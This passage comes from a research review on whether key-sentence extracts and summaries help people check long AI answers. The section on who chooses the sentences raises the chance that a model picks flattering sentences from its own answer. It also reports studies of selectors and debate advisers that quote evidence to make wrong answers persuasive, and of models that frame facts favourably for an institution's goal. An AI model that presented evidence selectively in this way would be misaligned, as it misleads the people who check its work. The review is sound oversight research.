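Much of this overlap comes from a shared preference for early or long sentences. After subtracting the overlap that position and length alone would produce, two readers shared 0.6 sentences and the two models shared 2.8. The models' figure is unusually high, as the median pair of models shared about 1.3. The researchers found that about half of the gap between the two models and the readers came from their procedure, which used each model's top choices but a random sample of each reader's highlights. No model agreed with readers detectably more than readers agreed with each other. This was also true of four versions of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 that the researchers added after the main analysis.

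The same researchers report a more favourable comparison in *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026). GPT-5.4 selected 38.4 percent of the sentences that the most readers had marked, compared with 19.9 percent of unmarked sentences of similar length and position on the same page. By this measure, it was about as good as one human reader at predicting what the others would mark, and Claude Opus 5 was slightly better. A word-counting method from 1958 produced a gap between marked and unmarked sentences almost half as large as GPT-5.4's. Selecting the first sentences produced no gap once the researchers controlled for position.

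Asking GPT-5.4 to rank sentences by importance worked about twice as well as asking it which sentences a typical reader would highlight, even though the second prompt sounds closer to the goal. This is a reason to test several prompts on labelled answers before choosing one.

People should agree better about key sentences in a long answer than Glasp's users did about highlights, because annotators share a question while readers of web pages want different things. But the same pattern appears in tasks with shared instructions, where models agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other. When Amar and colleagues had models and people select text for the same requests, kappa was 0.70 among three models, 0.59 between two people and 0.61 between people and models. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan found that a model judging whether a response included a given point agreed with each of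 two annotators more often than the annotators agreed with each other.

These studies suggest that a good current model selects important text about as well as an additional human annotator would. None of them used Potluri and colleagues' test answers, and apparently nobody has published a current model's score on them to compare with T5's 0.69 and the human 0.77. A new test should report separate results for answers whose key sentence comes after the first three sentences, since a program can do well on the others just by choosing from the opening sentences.

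High agreement among models also makes a second model a poor check on the first one's selection. Agreement between two people choosing independently is decent evidence that a sentence matters to readers, but two models may agree only because they share a preference. Both could also skip the sentence a physician would look at first.

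## Making the sentences readable alone and testing whether they still answer the question

A well-chosen key sentence can mislead readers when it stands alone. It may contain a "this" or a "they" that now refers to nothing, or depend on a condition in the next sentence. Potluri and colleagues used a program that repairs some of these problems, then asked hundreds of people whether the resulting sentences still answered the question.

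### How copied sentences mislead

A summary made only of copied sentences can still misrepresent its source, even though it contains no invented words. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) tested for this in *Extractive is not Faithful*, using 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The summaries came from 16 methods that copy sentences or parts of sentences, and four annotators checked them for five kinds of error.

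One of the articles, about Mount Everest, begins by saying that most climbers never reach the top but do leave thousands of pounds of trash. "That's why", it continues, a team from the Indian army plans to collect some of it. One summary left out the sentence about trash but kept the ones before and after it, so the army seems to be going because most climbers fail. Another joined two fragments in a way that suggests 200 climbers died cleaning up trash, when they died trying to climb the mountain. A third opened with "But they do leave their trash", so readers can't tell who "they" are.

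| Error | What goes wrong | Share of summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect reference | A word such as "that" or "she" now points to the wrong thing | 3.9 |
| Incomplete reference | Such a word points to nothing, or could point to several things | 15.4 |
| Incorrect link | A word such as "but", or a sentence fragment, connects to the wrong statement | 1.1 |
| Incomplete link | Such a word or fragment lacks the statement it needs | 10.7 |
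| Other misleading selection | The choice of sentences gives a wrong impression in some other way | 4.9 |

At least one of these errors appeared in 30.3 percent of the summaries. Zhang and colleagues compare this with two earlier studies of abstractive summaries of the same kind of article, which found errors in about 30 and 42 percent. But the earlier 30 percent figure counts only summaries that the source does not support. Of the errors in the copied summaries, only incorrect references and incorrect links clearly make a summary unsupported, and they affected at most 5 percent of those summaries. Copying looks much safer by this stricter standard, although the abstractive systems in the earlier studies were much weaker than today's.

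Taking the first three sentences caused the fewest errors, because the opening of an article usually makes sense on its own. The selections that best matched a human-written summary caused the most errors, since they often included sentences from the middle. So as a program gets better at finding the main content, it may also produce more summaries that are hard to understand on their own. This matters for long answers because 56 percent of the human selections in Potluri and colleagues' data leave out the answer's opening sentence.

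The rates for news may not apply to long answers, partly because the reader of a key sentence also sees the question. For example, in one extract, "it" was used throughout Chinese history to justify overthrowing emperors. The reader can tell what "it" means because the question is about the mandate of heaven, the traditional claim that heaven chose the ruler. But the question doesn't always help. When someone asks why malnourished people have bloated stomachs, an extract that begins "This causes fluid to leave the vessels" omits the cause they asked about.

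When an extract drops a condition, the loss is harder to notice than a missing reference because the sentence still reads well. Another answer says that some animals are believed to detect earthquakes hours or days ahead, then adds that nobody knows whether this is plausible. An extract with only the first statement makes a stronger claim than the answer did, and someone checking it might wrongly criticize the answer for lacking a qualification. Highlighting the sentence within the answer avoids this problem if the person reads the surrounding text.

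### Rewriting a sentence to stand alone

Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, defined a way to repair extracts. Given a sentence *s* and its context *c*, a rewrite *s′* is valid if it meets two conditions:

1. A reader can interpret *s′* without any context.
2. *s′* alone is true in exactly the same circumstances as *s* in context *c*.

For example, a Wikipedia article about Croatia's football team says that "their best result thus far" was reaching the 2018 final. The rewritten sentence replaces "their" with the team's name and adds "in the FIFA World Cup". Other common edits are completing a partial name, removing a connecting phrase such as "for instance", and adding a place or time that applies to the whole sentence.

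The second condition covers what a sentence states but not what it implies. If someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup, the sentence about the 2018 final implies that it hasn't. A valid rewrite doesn't have to preserve that implication, even though it is the answer to the question. A minimal edit will often keep it, but the definition doesn't guarantee that a decontextualized key sentence is adequate.

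Choi and colleagues trained versions of T5, the text-to-text model that Potluri and colleagues also used to select sentences, on 11,290 sentences from Wikipedia. The input consists of the page title, the section headings, the sentences before the target, the target itself and the sentences after it, with markers in between. The model outputs one of three categories, followed by a sentence:

- *Done* means that the model has rewritten the sentence.
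- *Unnecessary* means that the sentence already makes sense alone.
- *Infeasible* means that a small edit can't make it stand alone.

In the last two cases, the model returns the sentence unchanged. Human annotators edited 60 percent of the training sentences, left 31 percent as they were and called 9 percent infeasible. One infeasible sentence says that "the metals' ratios are even greater", which makes no sense without the previous sentence, which compares melting ice with heating water.

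Two of the researchers compared the largest model's rewrites of 100 sentences with human ones. They judged 67.5 percent of the model's rewrites and 78.5 percent of the human ones to be sufficiently and correctly decontextualized. The model rarely invented facts. It mostly fell short by changing too little, often failing to clarify an ambiguous name or add a missing date.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether readers like such sentences. They took 150 questions with short factual answers and showed raters two versions of each answer, with ten raters per comparison. Raters preferred a human-written rewrite to the original sentence in 48 percent of cases and the original in 28 percent. They preferred the rewrite to the whole paragraph by 55 to 30 percent. They had no preference in the remaining cases. The researchers told raters to consider how confident they were that the answer was correct,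 so some may have preferred the rewrites because the rewrites sounded more convincing. The study did not measure whether raters could tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### Applying the method to long answers

Potluri and colleagues used a version of this rewriting program trained only on Wikipedia. Most of their answers came from Reddit, and Choi and colleagues had warned that social media posts are harder to decontextualize because they depend on their social setting. Reddit answers also have no page title, so Potluri and colleagues put the question in its place.

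The program ran only when the human selection left out the answer's first sentence, and then only on the first key sentence. If a second key sentence also began with "this", the program left it unchanged.

The program edited 17.1 percent of the inputs, compared with 60 percent in its training data. It labelled 34 percent of the ELI5 sentences infeasible, compared with about 14 percent of those from Wikipedia and 15 percent from WebGPT. Raters saw these infeasible sentences unchanged. A checking tool could instead show them together with the neighbouring sentences.

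The researchers inspected 50 of the program's edits to answers from ELI5 and WebGPT. Of these, 42 kept the meaning and 44 resolved the unclear references. In a separate random sample of 50 outputs, the program had chosen the right category in 45. The researchers called this performance "surprisingly robust", which is fair for a program working on unfamiliar text. But eight of the 50 edits changed the meaning, which is a high rate for a tool that shows people what an answer claims.

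In the car-sickness sentence, the program changed "these parts" to "the eyes, ears, and muscles" and left the rest alone. Raters judged both versions faithful, but found the original only partly adequate and the rewrite fully adequate.

Some edits are larger. An answer about Major League Soccer's All-Star Game says that the league first used a traditional format and that "this eventually evolved" into the current system. To explain "this", the program copied most of the previous sentence into the new one. It also changed the subject, so that the game, instead of the league, adopted the format. Changing the subject doesn't matter much here, but it could in an answer about who is legally responsible for something.

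### The 2023 user study

Potluri and colleagues had people rate four summaries of each of 175 answers: the gold sentences that human annotators had selected, the same sentences after decontextualization, a summary by Pegasus and a summary by GPT-3. The researchers chose 150 of the answers at random, then added 25 in which the program had edited a key sentence. In total, 63 of the 175 answers had such an edit.

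The study used 561 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who earned 50 cents per task. Each worker saw only one version of the summary for any given answer and didn't know which method had produced it.

In the first stage, workers saw only the question and the summary, and rated the summary's fluency (yes or no) and adequacy (yes, partially or no). In the second, they also saw the full answer, and judged whether the summary was faithful to it (yes or no) and whether the full answer was adequate (yes, partially or no).

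Rating the full answer keeps the researchers from blaming a summary for a fault in the original. The fluency guidelines covered unclear references as well as grammar, so a sentence could fail because "these parts" was unclear. The earthquake extract was one of the examples of an unfaithful summary, so workers had some guidance about summaries that leave out conditions.

Kappa was 0.51 for fluency, 0.51 for faithfulness and 0.47 for the adequacy of the full answer. It was 0.37 for the adequacy of the summary, slightly below the range usually called moderate. People often disagreed about whether a summary was sufficient, perhaps because some already knew more about the topic.

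The table gives the percentage of ratings in each category, except in the last column.

| Summary | Fluent | Adequate | Partly adequate | Not adequate | Faithful | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasus | 89.7 | 62.5 | 31.4 | 6.1 | 83.2 | 65.7 |
| Gold sentences | 85.5 | 61.0 | 32.6 | 6.4 | 84.0 | 60.1 |
| Gold, decontextualized | 88.6 | 66.5 | 25.9 | 7.6 | 84.4 | 67.0 |
| GPT-3 | 94.1 | 67.8 | 26.5 | 5.7 | 85.3 | 67.0 |

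Raters called the full answers adequate about 82 percent of the time, so shortening them lowered this share by 14 to 21 points. Few summaries were useless, and most of the loss came from summaries that answered only part of the question.

Decontextualization clearly improved the summaries it changed. For the 63 answers whose summaries were edited, the share of "adequate" ratings rose from 56.6 to 70.4 percent, and fluency rose from 83.6 to 93.7 percent. Faithfulness rose by only one point. For the other 112 answers, the gold and decontextualized summaries were identical, and their adequacy scores work out to about 63 and 64 percent. Since raters gave identical texts nearly the same scores, the gain on the edited summaries is probably real.

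The overall gain in the table is larger than it would be for a typical set of answers, because the researchers deliberately added edited ones. Edits make up 36 percent of the study's answers but only 17.1 percent of the program's inputs. At the lower rate, a 14-point improvement on the edited answers would raise overall adequacy by between two and three points, instead of the 5.5 points in the table.

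GPT-3 scored highest on each of the three ratings, though only by about one point on faithfulness. Its lead on faithfulness is a little surprising, since the gold sentences were copied word for word from the answer. One reason may be that the faithfulness question was about the main idea. A paraphrase can capture all of that idea where a copied sentence captures only half, even if the paraphrase gets a detail wrong.

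GPT-3 also had help, because its prompt specified how many sentences the human selection contained. Its summaries were about a third shorter than the decontextualized sentences, averaging 31 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 48, and did equally well on the combined measure. The extractive summaries had an advantage too, since people had chosen their sentences. They would probably have done worse if a program had made the selection.

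### How the combined share was computed

The 65.7 percent pass rate for the Pegasus summaries looks impossible. A summary must be adequate to pass all three tests, but only 62.5 percent of the ratings called the Pegasus summaries adequate.

Potluri and colleagues don't give a formula for the combined share, but a difference in counting could explain this. The adequacy figures match shares of individual ratings, with three ratings for each of the 175 summaries. Elsewhere, the researchers count a summary as functional (fluent, adequate and faithful) if a majority of its raters approved. They probably counted the same way for the last column.

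Counting by majority can give a higher share of "yes" than counting individual ratings. If two of three raters call a summary adequate, it counts as a full "yes" by majority but as two thirds of a "yes" when ratings are counted individually. If each rating independently had a 62.5 percent chance of being "yes", about 68 percent of summaries would have a "yes" majority, so a combined share of 65.7 percent is possible.

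Some answers may also be missing from the combined figures, because 60.1 percent of 175 isn't a whole number of summaries. These figures are safer to compare with one another than with those in the other columns. The differences between 65.7 and 67.0 percent are too small to mean much.

The researchers also report that of the 168 full answers that most of their raters judged adequate, 160 (95 percent) had at least one functional summary among the four. This shows that people can shorten most answers of this kind successfully. Any one method, however, gives the reader a functional summary for closer to two in three answers. Reaching 95 percent would require somebody to read each full answer to know which of the four summaries to show.

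### Why summaries failed

To find out what went wrong, Potluri and colleagues examined 60 fluent summaries that were unfaithful or not fully adequate, even though the full answers were adequate.

About 60 percent of the failed summaries needed a few more sentences. Often the answer gave several reasons and the summary included only one. In a few cases, the summary left out a counterexample or a disclaimer, such as a note that the writer was talking about poverty in the United States. The study's design probably made this problem more common, because the annotators had chosen as few sentences as possible and GPT-3 had to match their number.

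About 25 percent came from answers that nobody could shorten without extensive rewriting. One such answer explains why Barack Obama couldn't pass whatever he wanted when his party had a large majority in Congress. One senator took his seat late and another was dying, so the Democrats had enough votes to overcome obstruction for only about 20 working days, and then only if all of them agreed. The annotators chose the sentence about the 20 days. Raters found it neither adequate nor faithful, and the rewriting program left it unchanged. An abstractive summary that named both senators did better, but raters found it only partly adequate.

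About 10 percent of the summaries that raters had called fluent contained summarization errors, such as an unresolved reference or an invented detail. This figure probably understates how often references cause problems, because most sentences with an obviously missing reference would have failed the fluency test.

An incomplete summary can mislead someone checking an answer even if everything in it is correct. If it gives only one of three reasons, a reader can verify that reason and wrongly conclude that the whole answer is sound. A tool could reduce this risk by showing how many key points the answer contains, or by linking each displayed sentence to its place in the full text.

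None of the raters judged whether an answer was true, so the study doesn't show whether a summary made errors easier or harder to notice. The source answers were also written by people. Current chatbots tend to write longer, more polished answers, and their mistakes may be harder to notice.

### Rewriting with newer models

Newer systems often ask a general language model to do the rewriting. *FaithLens* (2025), a project on detecting unfaithful text, uses a prompt that contains a passage and a claim from it. The model first decides whether the claim can stand alone, and if it can't, makes the smallest revision that fixes it. One example in the prompt changes "It can also provide an easy way" to "Poetry can provide an easy way" in a claim about children remembering a lesson. The prompt has no infeasible category for sentences that a small edit can't repair, so a model that follows it has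 to rewrite those too.

Simple prompting doesn't always beat the older programs. In *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning*, Deng, Chen and Vlachos (2025) compared methods on Choi and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences using SARI, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how well the words a program adds, keeps and deletes match those in human rewrites. GPT-4o scored 0.37 with a standard prompt, while the largest 2021 model scored 0.52. GPT-4o may have rewritten too freely, since its sentences also shared less wording overall with the human versions, which needed only about six extra words on average.

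The researchers raised GPT-4o's score to 0.50 by dividing the task into steps. The model splits the sentence and its context into short units of meaning, identifies the unclear units, finds the context that explains each one, and adds it. The researchers designed the method to restore causes, conditions and contrasts as well as names. But adding context can make a sentence harder to understand, even when the new words come from the source. In one of their examples, an actress named Davidson left a television role in 1988 and returned in 1999, and two others played it in between. In the rewrite, she originated the role "before departing in 1988, until Davidson's return in 1999", with no mention of the other two.

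A sentence can also seem complete but lack context that a fact-checker needs. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a podcast about electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" reads well alone, but someone who looks it up might find that he opposes regulating healthcare and conclude that the claim is false.

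The researchers test for this problem by comparing a claim with a second version that contains as much context as possible. Software searches for evidence on each version separately and decides whether the evidence supports it. Missing context matters most if the two verdicts differ. The researchers used claims from 396 answers by Microsoft Copilot, so their test is more relevant to current chatbots than the 2023 study. They extracted the claims with GPT-4o, using their own method, Claimify, and three others.

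Claimify did best, with acceptable results for about 81 percent of its claims when the software used Google. The verdict changed for about 12 percent. For the other 8 percent, the evidence supported the short claim but not the fuller one, so the software could have been relying on facts about a different person or event. Some verdicts may have changed only because the two searches found different pages, which can happen even when the missing context doesn't matter. The test measures automatic fact-checking, so it can't show how often a person would reach the wrong verdict.

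The researchers used an automatic measure to check whether Claimify's claims followed from the answer, and 99 percent did. That measure disagreed with their own labels in 5 of 80 cases, so the true figure could be somewhat lower. Claimify probably scores this well partly because it leaves out any sentence whose meaning the model can't determine from the question and the surrounding text. This is sensible for automatic fact-checking, but a person should probably see those sentences, with a warning, because an ambiguous sentence may well be the answer's main claim.

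Claimify also puts inferred words in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". Key-sentence summaries could do the same, so that readers could see which words the program had added and ignore any that looked wrong.

### Summaries by newer models

Current models could probably write better summaries than GPT-3 did, though apparently nobody has repeated the 2023 user study with them. Related studies suggest that current models write well and include more of the content, but still tend to leave out conditions.

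Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts to see whether the summaries broadened the conclusions. A model might turn a result about the people in a study into a statement about people in general, change the past tense to the present, or turn a finding into a recommendation. For example, one trial found that a diabetes drug worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks, at two doses, in young people, most of whom were taking other treatment. A summary by Llama 3.3 called the drug effective and safe for young people with type 2 diabetes.

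Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the prompt told the model not to introduce inaccuracies, the number of such summaries rose to 80. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in those experts wrote for a medical journal's readers. Claude models were an exception, since their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

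The standard is strict, because a change of tense is enough to count and some of the broader conclusions may have been true. The newest models in the study were tested in March 2025, so current ones may behave differently. Still, copying has an advantage here, because a copied sentence keeps its own tense, numbers and conditions and can lose only those stated in other sentences.

More recent evidence doesn't suggest that stronger models solve the problem. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) covers 28 models. Models that reason before writing produced more complete and concise summaries, but not more faithful ones. GPT-5 scored 96.4 percent on faithfulness, not meaningfully better than GPT-4o. Qwen3-235B scored 93.9 percent with reasoning and 95.3 percent without it. These scores are high, but a remaining error could still be in the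 claim a reader wants to check.

The length of a summary also affects how faithful it appears. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), GPT-5.1 judged whether retrieved documents supported a model's answers, using 50 answers for each of three prompt styles. Concise answers scored 0.18 higher than verbose ones on a scale from 0 to 1, but much of that gap arose because they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. When the researchers controlled for length, the verbose answers did better. The 2023 user study didn't control for length, so GPT-3's small lead in faithfulness may partly reflect its shorter summaries. A new comparison should count errors per claim as well as per summary, and record which of the answer's main claims each summary leaves out.

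## How to test whether key sentences help people catch errors

To find out whether key sentences help readers catch errors, researchers would have to show readers some wrong answers and count how many they accept. Key sentences could help by directing attention to the claims that matter, but they could also hurt by leaving out the errors or making an answer look more orderly and credible than it is.

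### Attention and credibility

People often miss errors until they know where to look. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts evaluated a system that answers questions about scholarly papers. The system often invented citation details, but the experts rarely noticed, and one noticed only because the mistakes involved their own name. In a later round, the experts had a list of error types, and invented details were among the errors they reported most often.

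Key sentences could help less than that list, which pointed to places where mistakes are likely. Key sentences point to what is important, and the mistakes may be somewhere else.

The effect on credibility is harder to predict. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating model answers relied heavily on surface cues such as length, formality and the number of citations. A short extract has fewer of these cues, but a crisp sentence on its own may look as if someone has already checked it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a similar uncertainty about elaborate-looking work, which could make reviewers worse at spotting errors or make them more suspicious because there is more to doubt. Its reviewers were language models, so the study can't show how people react.

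### How many errors a reader would see

The risk that key sentences leave out errors is easier to estimate. Potluri and colleagues' annotators typically chose 1.6 of an answer's 6.2 sentences. If errors were spread evenly over sentences, someone who saw only the chosen ones would see about 26 percent of the errors. Key sentences are longer than average, making up 35 of the answer's 118 tokens, so the figure would be about 30 percent if errors were spread evenly over tokens.

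Errors may not be spread evenly. If *k* is the share of sentences shown, and a shown sentence is *r* times as likely to contain an error as an omitted one, then:

visible share of errors = kr / (kr + 1 − k)

| Error rate in key sentences compared with the rest | Visible errors (%) |
|---|---|
| One third | 10 |
| Half | 15 |
| The same | 26 |
| Double | 41 |
| Triple | 51 |

So even if key sentences were twice as error-prone as the others, readers who saw only those sentences would miss most of the errors. To do better than people reading full answers, they would have to catch a much larger share of the errors they see. If people reading full answers catch 20 percent of all errors, and the key sentences contain 26 percent of all errors, people reading only the key sentences would have to catch more than three quarters of the errors in them.

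Evidence is mixed on whether errors are more common in an answer's most important claims. Wanner and colleagues had GPT-4o write paragraph-length answers, then checked each claim automatically against source documents. When the question had a single answer, such as the name of Geronimo's tribe, the documents supported 73 percent of the vital claims and 83 percent of all claims. A vital claim was therefore about 1.8 times as likely to be unsupported as a non-vital one. At that ratio, an extract of the usual length would include about 39 percent of the errors. For open-ended requests, the documents supported vital claims and all claims at almost the same rate.

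Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found the opposite pattern in biographies, also written by GPT-4o. About 97 percent of the facts in the first sentence were correct, compared with 91 percent in later sentences. The later sentences together contained an average of 60 facts per biography, so they had between five and six errors. If the first sentence had five facts, it would contain about 0.15 errors on average, and a reader who saw only that sentence would see less than 3 percent of the biography's errors.

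Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for this decline and found support for one, that accuracy falls as the model writes more about a single topic. Biographies that covered two topics in 200 words each were two to three percentage points more accurate than those that covered one in 400. The model seems to use its most reliable facts first and then add less reliable ones. Early mistakes didn't cause many later ones. When the researchers planted a false date in the opening sentence, the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before. The length of the preceding text didn't matter either.

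The two findings are compatible. In a trivia question, the requested fact may be obscure and the background well known, while a biography usually opens with what everyone knows about the person. Explanations of why something happens could follow either pattern. Position alone isn't a reliable guide to where errors are. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* that unsupported content gathered near the end of long document summaries written by most of the models they tested, but not in Mistral's summaries.

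*Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024) could help fill this gap. Experts marked exactly where errors occurred in answers to Reddit questions written by people and by GPT-4. Researchers could label the key sentences in the same answers and count how many marked errors fall inside them. The experts also marked answers as incomplete, but neither an extract nor a highlight can show information that is missing from the answer.

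Highlighting key sentences in the full text reduces the risk because the other sentences are still on the screen, but readers may skip the unmarked ones. If they read half of the unmarked sentences and errors are spread evenly, they will see about 63 percent of the errors. If they ignore the unmarked sentences, they will see only the same 26 percent.

### Who chooses the sentences

The model that wrote the answer could also choose its key sentences. This takes little extra compute, but the model might choose the sentences that make its answer look best. A second model would be more independent, although the Glasp comparison suggests that models tend to rate the same things as important. A person would be the most independent, but would have to read the whole answer, which is the work the aid should save.

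*Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) provides the closest evidence that selected sentences can mislead. The researchers used reading-comprehension exams with four possible answers per question. A program received one answer, right or wrong, and chose the sentence from the passage that best supported it. People then answered the question after seeing only that sentence.

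Readers picked a given wrong answer 15.8 percent of the time when they saw no sentence, and 31.1 percent of the time when they saw a sentence chosen to support it. Sentences chosen to support the right answer raised its share from 52.5 to 74.6 percent. Every sentence was a genuine quotation. When people chose the sentences instead of a program, readers picked the wrong answer about as often (30.4 percent), so the selector's aim seems to matter more than whether the selector is a person or a program.

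This is a pessimistic test of key sentences because the program was designed to persuade and the exam's wrong answers were designed to be plausible. A selector designed to summarize should do less harm.

Later experiments let a model argue as well as quote. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people answered questions about stories they couldn't see. One AI adviser quoted the story to argue for an assigned answer, which was right half the time, and software confirmed which quotes were genuine. People were right 78 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. When two advisers argued for opposite answers, accuracy rose to 88 percent. When a language model was the judge instead, more persuasive single advisers led to lower accuracy.

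More quotation doesn't necessarily make judges more accurate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human advisers quoted more densely from the hidden story when they worked alone than when they faced an opponent, but judges were right 74 percent of the time with one adviser and 84 percent with two. With AI advisers, adding an opponent didn't improve accuracy (80 percent with one adviser, 78 percent with two).

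In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 before and after talking to GPT-4o. When people were right at first and a single adviser argued against them, only 49 percent were still right at the end. Of those who were wrong at first, 75 percent changed their minds when the adviser was right. These conversations were much more persuasive than a highlighted sentence would be, but people had the same trouble telling good guidance from bad.

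Models with an ordinary business goal may not be so selective. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 model configurations six facts about a decision, three favourable and three unfavourable, and asked for a summary. In one version, the model worked for an institution that wanted, for example, more people to enrol. This goal hardly changed which facts the models included. GPT-5.4 showed no shift towards favourable facts, and the largest shift, by Llama 3.1 8B, was about one fact per eleven summaries. The models instead moved favourable facts forward and described them in more flattering language.

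A selector that copies sentences word for word can't change their language. But the *JANUS* result is only mildly reassuring, because a model with room for all six facts has little need to drop any, while a key-sentence summary has to drop most of the answer.

One possible safeguard is to use two selectors, one to mark the main claims and the other to mark the sentences most likely to be wrong. This resembles the opposed advisers. Perez and colleagues found that people could answer exam questions accurately from about a fifth of the passage when they saw evidence for every possible answer.

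### Why comprehension tests are not enough

Researchers have long tested summaries by asking readers questions about them. For *Ranking Sentences for Extractive Summarization with Reinforcement Learning*, Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) wrote 71 questions about 20 news articles, based on each article's human-written highlights. Five people answered the questions for each summary without seeing the article, and a partly correct answer earned half a mark. Readers of the team's extracted summaries scored 66.34 percent, compared with 36.33 percent for readers of the article's opening sentences and 28.73 percent for readers of an abstractive system's summaries.

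This is good evidence that choosing sentences well can preserve far more of the important content than taking the opening. But the test doesn't measure whether readers can spot a mistake. One question was how far a plane had descended in three minutes, and 28,000 feet counted as correct because the highlights gave that figure. If the article had been wrong, a reader who repeated the error would still have received full marks.

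The extract for the same article included an official report of a pressurization problem but left out that the officials had since backtracked. A comprehension test can detect this omission if it includes a question about it, but a reader who believes the original report can still do well on the other questions.

In *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards*, Arumae and Liu (2019) used the same idea to train a program. They rewarded it for extracts that helped fill in blanks in a human-written summary. Such a program learns to keep important claims whether or not they are true. A selector should do this, but someone still has to measure what readers do with a false claim once they see it.

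### Measuring detection

In a test of checking, the reader accepts or rejects each answer. Two rates describe the results:

H = wrong answers rejected / all wrong answers

F = right answers rejected / all right answers

The missed-error rate is 1 − H, and accuracy on right answers is 1 − F. If *b* is the base rate, the share of answers that are right, then:

overall accuracy = b(1 − F) + (1 − b)H

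reliance = b(1 − F) + (1 − b)(1 − H)

Overall accuracy can be misleading. If 80 percent of the answers are right, someone who accepts them all is 80 percent accurate and misses every error. An aid that makes people more willing to accept answers can therefore appear to improve their judgment.

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell right from wrong answers from a general tendency to accept or reject them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to checking AI-assisted work, with these formulas for sensitivity (d′) and bias (c):

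d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here, z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Sensitivity is 0 when people reject right and wrong answers equally often, and it rises as they get better at telling the two apart. A positive *c* means people are reluctant to reject answers. Some studies reverse the sign, including *Beyond AI advice* (2026), where a negative *c* means a tendency to accept.

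The following figures are invented to show how the measures can disagree.

| | Full answer | Aid A | Aid B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (H) | 60% | 40% | 75% |
| Right answers rejected (F) | 20% | 9% | 20% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| Bias (c) | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Accuracy if half the answers are right | 70% | 66% | 78% |
| Accuracy if 80 percent are right | 76% | 81% | 79% |

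Aid A makes people accept more answers without making them better at recognizing errors, so they miss 60 percent of the wrong answers instead of 40 percent. Yet it produces the highest accuracy when most answers are right. Studies of AI aids mostly report accuracy and agreement with the AI, which can conceal a change in how much evidence people require before accepting an answer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns about this problem.

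Accepting more isn't always a mistake. The best threshold for rejecting an answer depends on the base rate and on what is at stake:

β = (share right / share wrong) × (stakes for right answers / stakes for wrong answers)

The stakes for a right answer are the value of accepting it plus the harm of rejecting it, and the stakes for a wrong one are the value of catching it plus the harm of missing it. If 80 percent of answers are right and the stakes are equal, β is 4, so the reader should reject an answer only if what they noticed is at least four times as likely to occur in a wrong answer as in a right one. If the stakes are four times higher for wrong answers, as they might be for medical advice, β falls to 1 and Aid A's bias becomes harmful. Researchers should therefore state the base rate and report *H* and *F* separately, so that others can apply their own stakes.

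With a small sample, someone may catch every error or none, which makes z infinite. The usual correction adds half an error to the number caught and one to the total, so someone who catches four out of four gets a rate of 4.5/5, or 90 percent. The same correction applies to *F*.

### A study design

A useful experiment would randomly assign people to one of four versions of the same answers:

- the full answer
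- the key sentences alone
- the full answer with the key sentences highlighted
- randomly chosen sentences alone, with about as many words as the key sentences

Showing some participants random sentences instead of key sentences tests whether any benefit comes from good selection or just from having less to read. All participants should judge whether the full answer contains a factual error, and those who see an extract should know that it is one. Human annotators should choose the key sentences before anyone plants errors, so that the test measures the aid rather than a program's selection mistakes. A later study could add a model's selections.

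Each answer needs three versions: one correct, one with an error in a key sentence, and one with an error elsewhere. In the car-sickness answer, the error in the key sentence might be that motion sickness occurs when the signals from the eyes and ears agree. The error elsewhere might be that your inner ear senses no movement when you read in a moving car. The two errors should be about equally hard to notice, or the comparison will be unfair.

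Models can help write the errors for these tests. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) includes prompts for swapping names, reversing cause and effect, and leaving out something crucial. The swapping prompt also instructs the model to log the change and rate how hard it would be for a general reader to spot.

A person should check the answers that a model has altered. When Wanner and colleagues had a model change Geronimo's tribe from Apache to Sioux, the same sentence still called his band "Chiricahua Apache", so a careful reader could catch the error without knowing any history. Experts should also check the supposedly correct answers, because by the researchers' automatic measure, 45 percent of the unaltered answers to single-answer questions had at least one unsupported vital claim.

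People who see only the key sentences can't detect an error elsewhere in the answer, so they will probably reject answers with such errors about as often as they reject correct ones. Researchers can therefore make key sentences look more helpful by planting more of the errors in them. They should report results separately for errors inside and outside the key sentences, then weight those results by how often each kind occurs in real answers.

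Each person could judge 20 answers, of which 12 are correct, four have an error in a key sentence and four have one elsewhere. The researchers would tell participants that about 60 percent of the answers are correct. That share is probably lower than a good current model would achieve on everyday questions, but a more realistic one would require many more judgments to collect enough errors. People may be less watchful when errors are rare, so the study would be worth repeating with a higher share of correct answers.

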